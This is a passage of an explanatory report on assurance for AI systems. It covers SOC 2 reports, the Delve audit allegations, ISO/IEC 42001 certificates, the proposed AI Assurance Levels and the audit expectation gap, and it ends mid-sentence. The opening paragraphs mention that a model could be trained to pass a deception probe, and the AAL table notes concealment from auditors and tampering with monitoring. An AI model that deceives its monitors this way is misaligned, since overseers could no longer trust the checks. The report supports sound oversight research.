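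The trial's rules would also guard against selective reporting. An independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and a verifier would repeat the developer's analysis in a TEE and publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu doubted that TEEs could handle the largest models without prohibitive overhead, but the test of GLM-5.1 on isolated GPUs suggests that overhead is already becoming less of an obstacle.

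The objection they take most seriously is that their proposal might replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific. A probe can give the same result every time and still track something other than deception, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They hope that agreement among three different methods will make such errors less likely. If the trial can't produce reproducible evidence, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

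## What an auditor's signed opinion covers

The fifth claim on the ladder is that an independent professional vouches for a conclusion about the system. A test program returns 2.4%, but a person has to judge whether that is good enough. An auditor can weigh the figure against other evidence, such as documents and interviews with staff, and sign a judgement. Accountants call this service "assurance", and it gives readers better grounds for believing a claim than the company's word alone.

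Readers often confuse an audit opinion with a certificate or a test result. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot to banks might hold one of each:

- Test result: "The model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts."
- Audit opinion: "In our opinion, the company's statement that it tested every release in 2026 is fair, in all material respects."
- Certificate: "This company's management system conforms to the standard. Valid until 2029."

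A test result records the outcome of one procedure. An auditor's opinion is a firm's judgement about a claim, and the firm can attach reservations to it. A certificate normally gives the verdict without the reasoning. In an audit opinion, "material" means large enough to affect a reader's decision, so an auditor might still sign after finding that the company skipped the test for one trivial release out of 40.

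There is no settled term for this kind of work on AI. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Supkis Cheek, an executive at the accounting software company Caseware, calls it an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is often a regulated term.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer different levels of assurance, depending on how much work they do. Suppose the chatbot company claims that its staff review every conversation within 24 hours of the safety filter flagging it.

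For limited assurance, the auditor might ask staff how the reviews work, read the written procedure, and compare the monthly totals of flagged and reviewed conversations. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace a sample of flagged conversations to their reviews and check whether staff could have altered the times or left conversations off the list. The auditor then states positively that the claim is fair in all material respects.

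People can easily mistake the negative form for an all-clear. But an auditor who looks at very little will usually find very little.

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and accounting standards don't attach a percentage to it. Suppose the filter flagged 400 conversations and staff reviewed 20 of them late. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 27% chance of picking none of the late ones. Other evidence, such as a complaint or a gap in the staff rota, might still expose the problem.

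In the United States, accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement an examination and a limited-assurance engagement a review. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, proposed changes to its attestation standards in February 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*). Those standards govern SOC 2, the report that business customers most often request from software companies.

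### Inside a SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A podcast from the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy (2026), describes SOC reports as examinations of the controls that companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors have over their customers' data. A control is a rule or mechanism for preventing or catching a problem, such as cutting off a departing employee's access on their last day.

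| Part of the report | What it contains | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | The company's own statement that its description is accurate and its controls are sound | The auditor made this statement |
| System description | The company's account of the service and its controls | The report covers everything the company sells |
| Criteria | Security, plus any of four optional categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Every report covers privacy and accurate processing |
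| Type | Type 1 covers the controls' design on one date, and Type 2 also covers how they operated over a period | A Type 1 report shows that the controls work in practice |
| Period | A stretch of the past, often 6 or 12 months | The report describes the company today |
| Exceptions | Tests in which a control failed | A favourable opinion means that nothing failed |
| Excluded subcontractors | Suppliers whose controls the auditor did not examine | The report covers the whole service |
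| Controls left to the customer | Steps that customers must take themselves | Customers are protected once they buy the service |
| Restricted readership | The readers for whom the auditor wrote the report | Anybody can rely on it |

In a Type 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair, whether the company designed its controls suitably, and whether they operated effectively during the period. The auditor asks whether the controls give reasonable assurance, judged against the chosen criteria, that the company will keep its commitments to customers. The standard therefore depends partly on what the company has promised, and a company that promises less has less to control. The opinion itself also carries reasonable assurance, so the auditor is reasonably sure that the controls make it reasonably likely that the company keeps its commitments.

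The most consequential misreading is probably that a company that "has a SOC 2" has passed. Suppose the auditor finds that the chatbot company took weeks to cut off former employees' access. The auditor can sign a qualified opinion, which means the controls were effective except for this problem. If the problems are widespread, the auditor can give an adverse opinion, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. In all of these cases the company receives a report, and its sales staff can truthfully write that it has a SOC 2. A bank that asks suppliers only whether they have a SOC 2 would treat this company the same as one with an unqualified opinion.

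An auditor can also give an unqualified opinion when some tests find failures. If one of 25 former employees in the sample kept access for an extra week, the auditor lists an exception but may decide that another control, such as a monthly review of accounts, made up for it. A bank that cares about former employees' access has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

Excluded subcontractors matter especially for AI products. The chatbot company may rent its model from an AI developer and its servers from a cloud provider. It can "carve out" both, meaning the description names them but the auditor doesn't examine their controls. The bank would then have a genuine SOC 2 report on an AI product, but the report would cover neither the AI developer's controls nor the cloud provider's. The bank would also need those suppliers' own reports, which may cover different periods.

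Readers can just as easily miss the controls left to the customer. For example, the bank may be responsible for removing its former staff from the chatbot's administration page. If it forgets, a former employee could keep reading customers' conversations even though every control at the chatbot company works as described.

The report also goes out of date. If it covers 2026 and a bank reads it in November 2027, nearly 11 months have passed without examination. Companies often address such gaps with a letter from managers stating that nothing important has changed. This letter is a self-attestation, even if it comes with the auditor's report.

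The auditor restricts the report to readers who know enough about the service to interpret it, and companies usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. The public sees a badge on a website or, at most, a SOC 3 report, a short version without the detailed tests. The public therefore can't check the period, the exceptions or the exclusions.

### What the criteria ask about AI models

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. The criteria have no category for AI, but an auditor can still examine ordinary controls around a model, such as who may replace it and whether someone has to approve the change.

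State of AI, an unsigned online guide, quotes April 2026 advice from the audit firm Linford & Co that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. The guide says an auditor checks whether a company tested for bias, not whether the results were fair, and that model safety is outside the scope. For the 2.4% test, a SOC 2 auditor might confirm that the company ran it before every release and that a manager approved the result, but would give no opinion on whether 2.4% was low enough.

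The AICPA has proposed additions to its SOC 2 criteria but has not yet adopted them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported in October that the draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, gives mid-January as the deadline for comments. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported a companion proposal on how companies describe their systems.

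The draft SOC 2 criteria address AI through "points of focus", which are matters an auditor may consider when judging whether controls meet a criterion. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that the draft cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and adds no separate criterion for AI. Fitzgerald, whose employer sells compliance software, cites a count that found AI language in 17 of the 50. But companies don't have to satisfy each point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* reads the existing guidance the same way, with the company and its auditor deciding whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. Two auditors could therefore examine the same risk of prompt manipulation quite differently and both sign an unqualified opinion under the new criteria.

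Auditors will also need new skills. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, lists the competence of the audit team among the AI-related considerations for these reports. In the terms of the authentication logic, a reader who accepts an opinion about a model's controls assumes that the accountant is an authority on them. An accounting licence alone is weak evidence of that. (Separately, the AICPA has partnered with an AI insurance company on a certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.)

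### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that nobody had done it for hundreds of SOC 2 reports.

The allegations concerned Delve, a start-up founded in 2023. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes Delve's product as AI agents that collect evidence and write reports, so that a company can get through compliance in days instead of months. In January 2026, one of Delve's founders claimed that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

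Some auditors were already worried about quick reports. In the Journal of Accountancy's February article *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained about reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with low-cost auditors, but O'Brien's claim is easy to check by comparing a few reports.

In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company Delve of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using firms that rubber-stamped the results. The accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same standard text, including its grammatical errors. The test results were also allegedly complete before clients had submitted their company descriptions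 or any evidence.

Delve denied the claims. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

The figure of 493 out of 494 is not the strongest part of the accusation, because auditors' letters follow a standard form and small software companies that use the same cloud provider and compliance tool may have nearly identical controls. The shared errors suggest a common source, which could be a sloppy template or a fabricated report.

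The timing is much harder to explain innocently. IANS Research reports an allegation that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, when nobody could yet know whether a control had worked for the whole period. Delve's account might still explain this if the drafts contained default answers that an auditor later checked and replaced where necessary. The leaked files can't settle whether that happened because they were drafts, but the auditors' working papers probably could, since they should record what the auditors tested and when.

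The AICPA has since tightened its supervision of audit firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the same pattern of engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, though it does not name Delve. Such engagements do not meet professional standards, because an auditor must respond to each client's particular risks.

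In peer review, one accounting firm inspects another's work. According to a May 2026 alert for reviewers, a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to expose the problem. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, much as O'Brien suggested. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early whenever a firm that does SOC 2 work was due for inspection. Firms that fail the review may have to change their quality systems or let an outsider re-examine completed engagements.

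These measures should make copied reports riskier for the firms that sign them. They don't apply to software vendors, because vendors aren't accounting firms, and a bank that filed a report two years ago may never hear that a reviewer found fault with the firm that signed it. Some buyers now require independent verification before they rely on Delve-related reports, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

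### A false report and a misread one

LiteLLM, which makes open-source software that lets a program call many different AI models, was a Delve customer. Malware hit it in the same month as the allegations, and many people would naturally conclude that this proved its compliance papers worthless.

A successful attack on a company doesn't show that its audit report was unsound. An auditor can test the company's controls properly, find that they worked, and sign an accurate report, and attackers can still get in through a route the controls didn't cover. A company with a fabricated report, meanwhile, might never be attacked. To find out whether a LiteLLM report was sound, somebody would have to examine the auditor's work.

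As Corporate Compliance Insights puts it, a SOC 2 Type 2 report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". A reader who mistakes a sound report for one can correct the error by checking the scope, period and exceptions listed in it. Careful reading doesn't help much against a fabricated report, because a forger can describe a sensible scope and plausible tests. The reader needs evidence from outside the report, such as a peer review or a call to the auditor.

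A digital signature on a fabricated report would only identify the firm that signed it. A public log could help a little more if auditors had to register the hash of each piece of evidence when they collected it. A firm could not then easily invent six months of evidence at the end, though it could still register worthless files every week.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies increasingly display another credential, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, assign responsibility, monitor the results and correct problems.

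The certificate covers that management system, within a stated scope. Nexurion, a consultancy that sells help with the standard, tells customers that the certificate demonstrates "a management system capable of governing AI risk". Even in this marketing, Nexurion doesn't promise that any particular model is safe.

Suppose two chatbot companies run the ToxicChat test before every release. One refuses to release a model with a toxicity rate above 1%, and the other accepts anything below 10%. Both write down their limits, give reasons, record the results and review the policy each year. Both could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard sets no toxicity limit. The certificate covers the companies' procedures, so a customer who infers from it that the two chatbots are equally safe is mistaken. To prevent this mistake, international rules for certification bodies forbid companies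 to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging. A chatbot has no packaging, but a badge at the bottom of its web page can mislead customers in much the same way.

The certificate is still somewhat useful, because a company that has to record its test results and act on them is more likely to notice a bad model than one with no procedure. A buyer can also ask which parts of the company it covers, since a large company may have certified only one department.

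### The four AI Assurance Levels

Under SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor's conclusion largely excludes how AI systems behave. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the most advanced AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* that would cover this behaviour, along with the company's computing hardware and internal decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor did. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them, but they are candid about what each level would miss.

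| Level | Time and access | What a reader may assume | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of one system and some internal documents | Standard tests and a check of the documents found no glaring problem | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
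| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, logs and staff | The auditor checked the company's claims mainly against direct evidence, and tested the model that people use | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Collusion, or tampering with hardware or monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
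| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both 2027 dates depended on large investments starting soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

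An assurance level expresses confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So when a company advertises "audited at AAL-3", readers learn how deeply the auditor looked but still have to find out what the auditor concluded.

The names of the levels may also mislead readers. The PCAOB's attestation standard uses "moderate" for the assurance an accountant gives in a review, while other accounting standards call that assurance "limited". Brundage and colleagues use the two words for different levels, so an accountant could easily take an AAL-2 audit for something much shallower than it is. Readers could also take AAL-1 for something deeper than it is, since Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not count as an audit under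 some standards in other fields.

AAL-1 is much like the accountants' limited assurance. Its sample conclusion, reached after three weeks of testing, is also in the negative form: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, which could reveal that the company had published only the favourable ones. That would address the best-of-ten problem, at least for the tests the auditor repeated.

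Access to the whole company matters because an auditor can be right about one part and leave readers with a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's own staff use a stronger model without those safeguards. Or the chatbot may be very well protected against hackers while the files containing its weights are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had assessed.

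### Findings that expire

An accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days, because developers keep changing their models, filters and instructions. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. If a condition fails, the finding should automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until an auditor has reviewed the change.

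If an engineer loosens the chatbot's safety filter, for example, monitoring software would detect the change and mark the finding as under review. Its signature would still verify, so anyone relying on the finding would also have to check its current status, and someone trustworthy would have to keep that status up to date.

In their proposal, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change most often.

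It is difficult to decide which changes to a system should cancel an audit finding. If every small update did, most findings would be out of date most of the time, and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. If only a new model did, a company could remove its filters and keep its audited status. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. They also want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but a company with a favourable finding has a reason to describe a change as minor. Automatic comparison would catch a changed hash or setting without the company's help, but not a change in how people use the system.

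SOC 2 reports have no such mechanism. A Type 2 report covering 2026 remains a correct account of that year even after the company replaces its model, cloud provider and security team.

### Audits without an independent auditor

Many published "AI audits" lack an external, independent auditor, the most basic element of assurance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and analysed 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Most of the 58 had no such auditor. More than half did not specify an auditor's role, nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

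About two thirds of the documents propose a method instead of reporting an audit. The searches also ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many commercial audits are independent. They are better evidence that researchers use the word "audit" for work that an accountant would call self-assessment. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

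The practical reason for this is that developers have the data, the model and the logs, which outsiders often can't get. An internal team may understand a system far better than an outside auditor, and may well find more faults. But a reader outside the company can't tell a thorough internal review from a lenient one, and the team's managers may prefer good news.

Hiring an outside firm only partly removes the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may fear losing the next contract after an unfavourable finding. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, a public body to inspect the auditors' work, and research into ways of paying auditors other than through the audited company. For SOC 2 reports, the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor.

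## The audit expectation gap

A bank that treats a SOC 2 report as a security guarantee is making a kind of mistake that accountants have studied for about fifty years. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they give a true and fair view of its finances. Many readers believe the auditor has also ruled out fraud or confirmed that the company will survive. The audit expectation gap is researchers' term for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver.

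### Definitions from the 1970s

*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by the global accountancy body ACCA, traces the term to a 1974 article by Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. Liggio called the gap "The Accountant's Waterloo" and defined it as the difference between the performance expected by accountants and by users of accounts. By that definition, the gap would disappear if both groups expected the same performance, even if they expected very little.

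In the same year, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities began work under Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, appointed the commission, provided most of its funding, and asked it to compare what the public expects or needs with what auditors can reasonably accomplish. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) concluded that a gap existed and that the users of accounts were not mainly responsible for it. Many users misunderstood the auditor's role, but what they wanted was generally reasonable, except in the case of some people who sued auditors and some who wanted auditors to cover new kinds of information. The commission put most of the burden of narrowing the gap on auditors and on the companies that prepare accounts, because the profession had not kept up with changes in American business.

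### Porter's three components

Neither definition left much room for an auditor who simply does the job badly. Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, explain that the accounting researcher Porter corrected this in 1993 by measuring from society's expectations all the way down to the performance it perceives. Porter divided that distance into three components:

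- Unreasonable expectations: the difference between what society expects of auditors and what it can reasonably expect of them.
- Deficient standards: the difference between what society can reasonably expect and the duties that laws and professional standards currently impose.
- Deficient performance: the difference between those existing duties and how well society perceives auditors to carry them out.

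If *E* stands for society's expectations, *R* for reasonable expectations, *D* for existing duties and *P* for perceived performance, the components add up to the whole gap:

$$E-P=(E-R)+(R-D)+(D-P)$$

*R* is the hardest term to define. Porter's doctoral thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, counts a duty as reasonable if it is compatible with the auditor's role in society and worth its cost. A duty to detect every minor theft, such as a stolen box of pens, would not be worth its cost. The thesis recommends a different remedy for each component of the gap: education for unreasonable expectations, wider auditing standards for deficient standards, and stricter enforcement for deficient performance. Who has to act on a complaint therefore depends on how it is classified.

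Porter tested this scheme with a postal survey in New Zealand in 1989. The questionnaire covered 30 suggested duties of auditors, according to *The audit expectation gap*, a review of the research by Quick (2020). Respondents included auditors, company officers, financial analysts and auditing academics from the financial community, and lawyers, financial journalists and members of the general public from outside it. Porter used the answers to estimate how much each duty contributed to its component, and each component to the whole gap.

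Later researchers repeated the exercise elsewhere. The British figures below come from a 1999 survey by Porter and Gowthorpe, as reported in Boyle and Canning (2005), *The Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance*. The Libyan figures come from a 2017 study by Masoud, as summarised by Quick.

| Share of the gap | New Zealand, 1989 | Britain, 1999 | Libya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
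| Unreasonable expectations | 34% | 50% | 36% |
| Deficient standards | 50% | 42% | 49% |
| Deficient performance | 16% | 8% | 15% |

The top two rows are less solid than they look because they depend on where the researchers draw the line at *R*. If respondents decided that reporting suspected theft to the police was worth the cost after all, that duty would move from "unreasonable expectations" to "deficient standards". The blame would then move from the public to whoever writes the standards, even though nobody had changed their mind about what auditors do. The bottom row doesn't depend on this judgement because it covers duties that already exist. It is the smallest share in all three countries, but it measures the public's impression of auditors' work, most of which the public never sees.

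### ACCA's survey of 11,000 people

ACCA proposed a different division in 2019:

- Knowledge gap: the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do.
- Performance gap: the difference between what auditors do and what they are supposed to do.
- Evolution gap: the difference between what auditors are supposed to do and what the public wants.

In 1997, Pierce and Kilcommins measured what they called "user misunderstanding", which is much the same as the knowledge gap that ACCA later believed was new to the literature.

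The evolution gap combines two of Porter's components, since it includes every wish that goes beyond existing duties, reasonable or not. That avoids the argument about *R*, but gives standard-setters no help in deciding which wishes to grant. For the performance gap, ACCA used regulators' inspections of audit files instead of public opinion. Inspections are better evidence of what auditors did, but regulators tend to inspect riskier audits, so the results may not be typical.

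For the other two gaps, ACCA surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role from four options. Results ranged from 48% in Greece to 25% in Britain, the score expected from random guessing. However, the question was rather strict, because people could understand a good deal about audits and still choose a wrong answer. The correct answer was that an auditor "gives an opinion" on whether accounts give a true and fair view without material mistakes, and one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that there are no material mistakes.

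More than half of respondents (55%) agreed that there would be no company failures if auditors did their job as they should. ACCA treats this as a mistake about existing standards. But "as they should" could also refer to what auditors ought to be doing, so some respondents may have been criticising the standards. When ACCA asked whether audit should evolve to prevent company failures, 70% said yes. On fraud, 35% expected auditors always to find and report any fraud. Respondents were less keen to pay for this, and the most popular answer on fees was a small increase, which 34% chose.

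ACCA defines the overall gap as the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what it wants them to do. By this definition, someone who wants audits to prevent bankruptcies and wrongly believes they already do has no gap, and is content until a company fails. A parent who wants a safe chatbot and wrongly believes that a signed test result guarantees one is in the same position, and a survey of user satisfaction would not reveal the mistake.

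### The dispute over blame

Accountants have often blamed the gap on the public's ignorance, and some evidence supports them. Quick lists a 1994 survey by Epstein and Geiger in which 47% of US investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about fraud. No auditor can provide absolute assurance, because fraud often involves forged documents and people who lie to the auditor, and checking every transaction would cost more than most companies could pay.

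Critics reply that this explanation is too convenient for the profession. According to Pierce and Kilcommins, Sikka and colleagues argued in 1992 that education let accountants narrow the gap on their own terms while ignoring what other people took an audit to mean. Sikka and colleagues thought the public expects auditors to look for fraud because the demand for audits originally rested on that idea. Humphrey, Moizer and Turley argued in 1993 that the gap had lasted too long for ignorance alone to explain it, and that the profession could respond more actively to the people who relied on it.

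The history of auditing supports the critics on this point. According to Quick, finding fraud was once the main purpose of an audit. The emphasis later shifted to whether accounts were fair, and after a series of scandals regulators gradually gave auditors back some responsibility for fraud. People who expected auditors to look for fraud therefore had a basis for doing so. Auditors themselves have been unsure about this duty. In a 1991 study that Pierce and Kilcommins cite, almost half of the auditors considered detecting fraud one of their duties.

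A deeper version of the criticism is that the gap can never close. Porter's scheme needs one agreed value of *R*. If investors think an audit exists to catch crooks, and auditors think it exists to give an opinion on accounts, they will set *R* differently. Extending auditors' duties may not close the gap either, because expectations can rise as the duties grow. ACCA suspects this has happened since 1974.

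Pierce and Kilcommins object that Sikka and colleagues seem to ignore unreasonable expectations. The investors who wanted absolute assurance are a good example. The objection supports educating people about those expectations, but it doesn't excuse auditors from meeting the reasonable ones. ACCA, which represents accountants, now accepts this. It concedes that some in the profession may have used public misunderstanding as a reason to resist change, and it rejects that reasoning.

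### Longer audit reports

For a long time an auditor's report was a few standard sentences, so an obvious remedy was a longer report. Several experiments and surveys in Quick's review tested reports that explained the auditor's work and management's responsibilities. They mostly found that readers' views moved closer to auditors' views on the subjects the longer report covered. Manson and Zaman found this in Britain and Leung and Chau found it in Hong Kong, both in 2001.

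Changing the audit report also had unwelcome side effects. Hatherly, Innes and Brown gave British MBA students an expanded report in 1991, and it raised their expectations about matters the report did not mention. The researchers called this a halo effect and warned that it might widen the gap. In 1997 the same three researchers found that the expanded report narrowed the gap overall but moved some perceptions further from those of auditors. In Australia, Monroe and Woodliff found in 1994 that new wording removed some differences and created others. Quick reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell whether the gains outweighed the losses.

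A more recent reform requires auditors of listed companies to describe key audit matters, the issues that needed the most attention, such as the value of a property portfolio that rarely changes hands. Quick finds that studies of whether this information helps investors often detect no significant effect. Readers may also mistake a key audit matter for a reservation about the accounts, even though the auditor has examined the issue and been satisfied.

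Better wording can only help people who read it. ACCA quotes Britain's competition authority, which observed in 2018 that most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Quick's review also includes a 2015 Dutch survey by Litjens, van Buuren and Vergoossen. They found that the usual proposals had a limited effect, and that only information about the audit process and the company's ability to continue in business might narrow the gap for bankers, managers and auditors alike.

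### Teaching people about audits

Education has produced clearer results. Pierce and Kilcommins asked students in Dublin to rate their agreement with 86 statements about auditors, some correct and some incorrect, at the start and end of an academic year. Each answer scored from 0 for the best response to 4 for the worst, so the maximum misunderstanding score was 344.

| Students | Autumn | Summer | Change |
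|---|---|---|---|
| First-year business, no auditing | 172.5 | 166.9 | −5.6 |
| First-year accounting, no auditing | 169.8 | 163.7 | −6.1 |
| Second-year accounting, one auditing module | 156.9 | 126.0 | −30.9 |
| Third-year accounting, no auditing | 129.8 | 127.0 | −2.8 |
| Third-year accounting, full auditing course | 116.0 | 86.6 | −29.4 |

A student who chose the neutral answer every time would have scored 172, so the first-years began the year with almost no useful knowledge. The full auditing course cut misunderstanding by about a quarter, while the third-years who did not take it barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that the course worked, although students chose whether to take it and one of the researchers taught the auditing classes. After the course, the average answer was still one step from the best one.

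The course made much less difference to beliefs about fraud. On the eight statements about fraud, illegal acts and errors, scored out of 32, students who took the course improved by 2.6 points and those who didn't improved by 2.0. This fits Sikka and colleagues' claim that people keep seeing auditors as fraud detectors, whatever they are taught.

Knowing more about audits can also make people think less of auditors. Boyle and Canning asked students to rate how well auditors perform their existing duties, including 25 that concern fraud or a company's ability to stay in business. Each rating ran from 1 (very well) to 5 (very poorly), so a higher total means a lower opinion of auditors. Second-year students with no auditing education averaged a total of 68.3. Master's students, who had studied auditing for 22 weeks, averaged 80.6, more than one and a half standard deviations higher.

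These were different groups of people, and the master's students had more work experience, so the course may not explain the whole difference. When Boyle and Canning tested one group before and after a four-week module, the score rose only from 68.3 to 70.8, which could easily have been chance. They also acknowledge that they may have measured the scepticism of the two lecturers who taught all the groups. Still, it is plausible, as they suggest, that students who learn what auditors are supposed to do, and what can compromise their independence, have something to compare auditors' work with.

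Education can therefore narrow the knowledge gap while widening the perceived performance gap. This may disappoint accountants who hoped education would restore their reputation, but well-founded scepticism helps readers decide how far to rely on a report. A 22-week course is practical for accounting students, but, as Quick points out, nobody can teach auditing to millions of investors.

### DNA software that passed its audits

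Porter's components also apply to evidence about AI systems. American crime laboratories provide an example of deficient standards. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, many laboratories use software to estimate how strongly it points to a suspect. A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Laboratories cite their compliance with the standard to persuade judges to admit the results.

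Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard's requirements with its aims. They collected the five audit reports they could find in a public repository, all on STRmix, a program that its makers say 91 American laboratories use. They turned each "shall" in the standard into a question and looked for the answer in each report, interpreting vague requirements as permissively as possible. All five audits could pass on that reading but fell short of the standard's aims.

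Part of the problem was that the software relies on an analyst to enter how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can spoil the result. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the program then missed some people whose DNA was present. The Palm Beach and Maryland audits used the true number, which nobody knows in a real case, so they tested the software under better conditions than it would meet in use. The New York report also stated that a trained analyst would notice certain errors and correct them, but the laboratory never tested whether analysts could.

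The standard was also intended to make each audit set limits, so that a laboratory would not use the software on kinds of samples for which it had proved unreliable. None of the five reports set such limits based on the failures observed. This was possible because the standard often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue, which they can do with a paragraph of discussion and no testing.

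The permissive reading limits what the study can show. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard. An official assessor might be stricter, and five reports are a small sample when roughly a hundred probably exist. The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard permits, but weaker evidence of what most laboratories do. That is enough to show the problem with deficient standards. If an honest auditor signed the statement "this audit complies with ASB 018", the signature would be valid and the statement could be true, but a defendant might still face evidence from software that nobody had tested properly. At least one federal court has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting such evidence.

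Jin, Asemota and colleagues recommend that standards specify each party's duties, the minimum tests, and the steps from a test result to a decision. They also want people outside the laboratories to help write the standards, because those who use a standard tend to prefer flexibility. Both recommendations apply directly to AI safety tests, where a thin report could meet a requirement to "consider" misuse and still carry a valid signature.

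### Quarterly reports that "are true"

Misunderstanding of audits can affect the debate about AI even before AI audits exist. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an October 2026 article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares future AI auditors with the big accounting firms. It describes financial auditing as a system that assures the world's markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM "are true".

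In the United States, accountants audit public companies' annual statements but only review the quarterly ones, which gives limited assurance. The annual audit gives reasonable assurance, which still does not guarantee that the figures are true.

This is what ACCA calls a knowledge gap, and even investors have one. In a 2012 study included in Quick's review, Bedard and colleagues found that many American investors, even professionals, wrongly believed auditors had audited information outside the financial statements. The article's mistake is small, and its case for independent AI auditors doesn't depend on it. But the Coalition's staff gave input on the wording of an Illinois law that requires yearly audits of leading AI developers. If people this close to the subject expect an audit to establish that a company's reports are true, most readers of an AI audit will probably expect at least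 as much.

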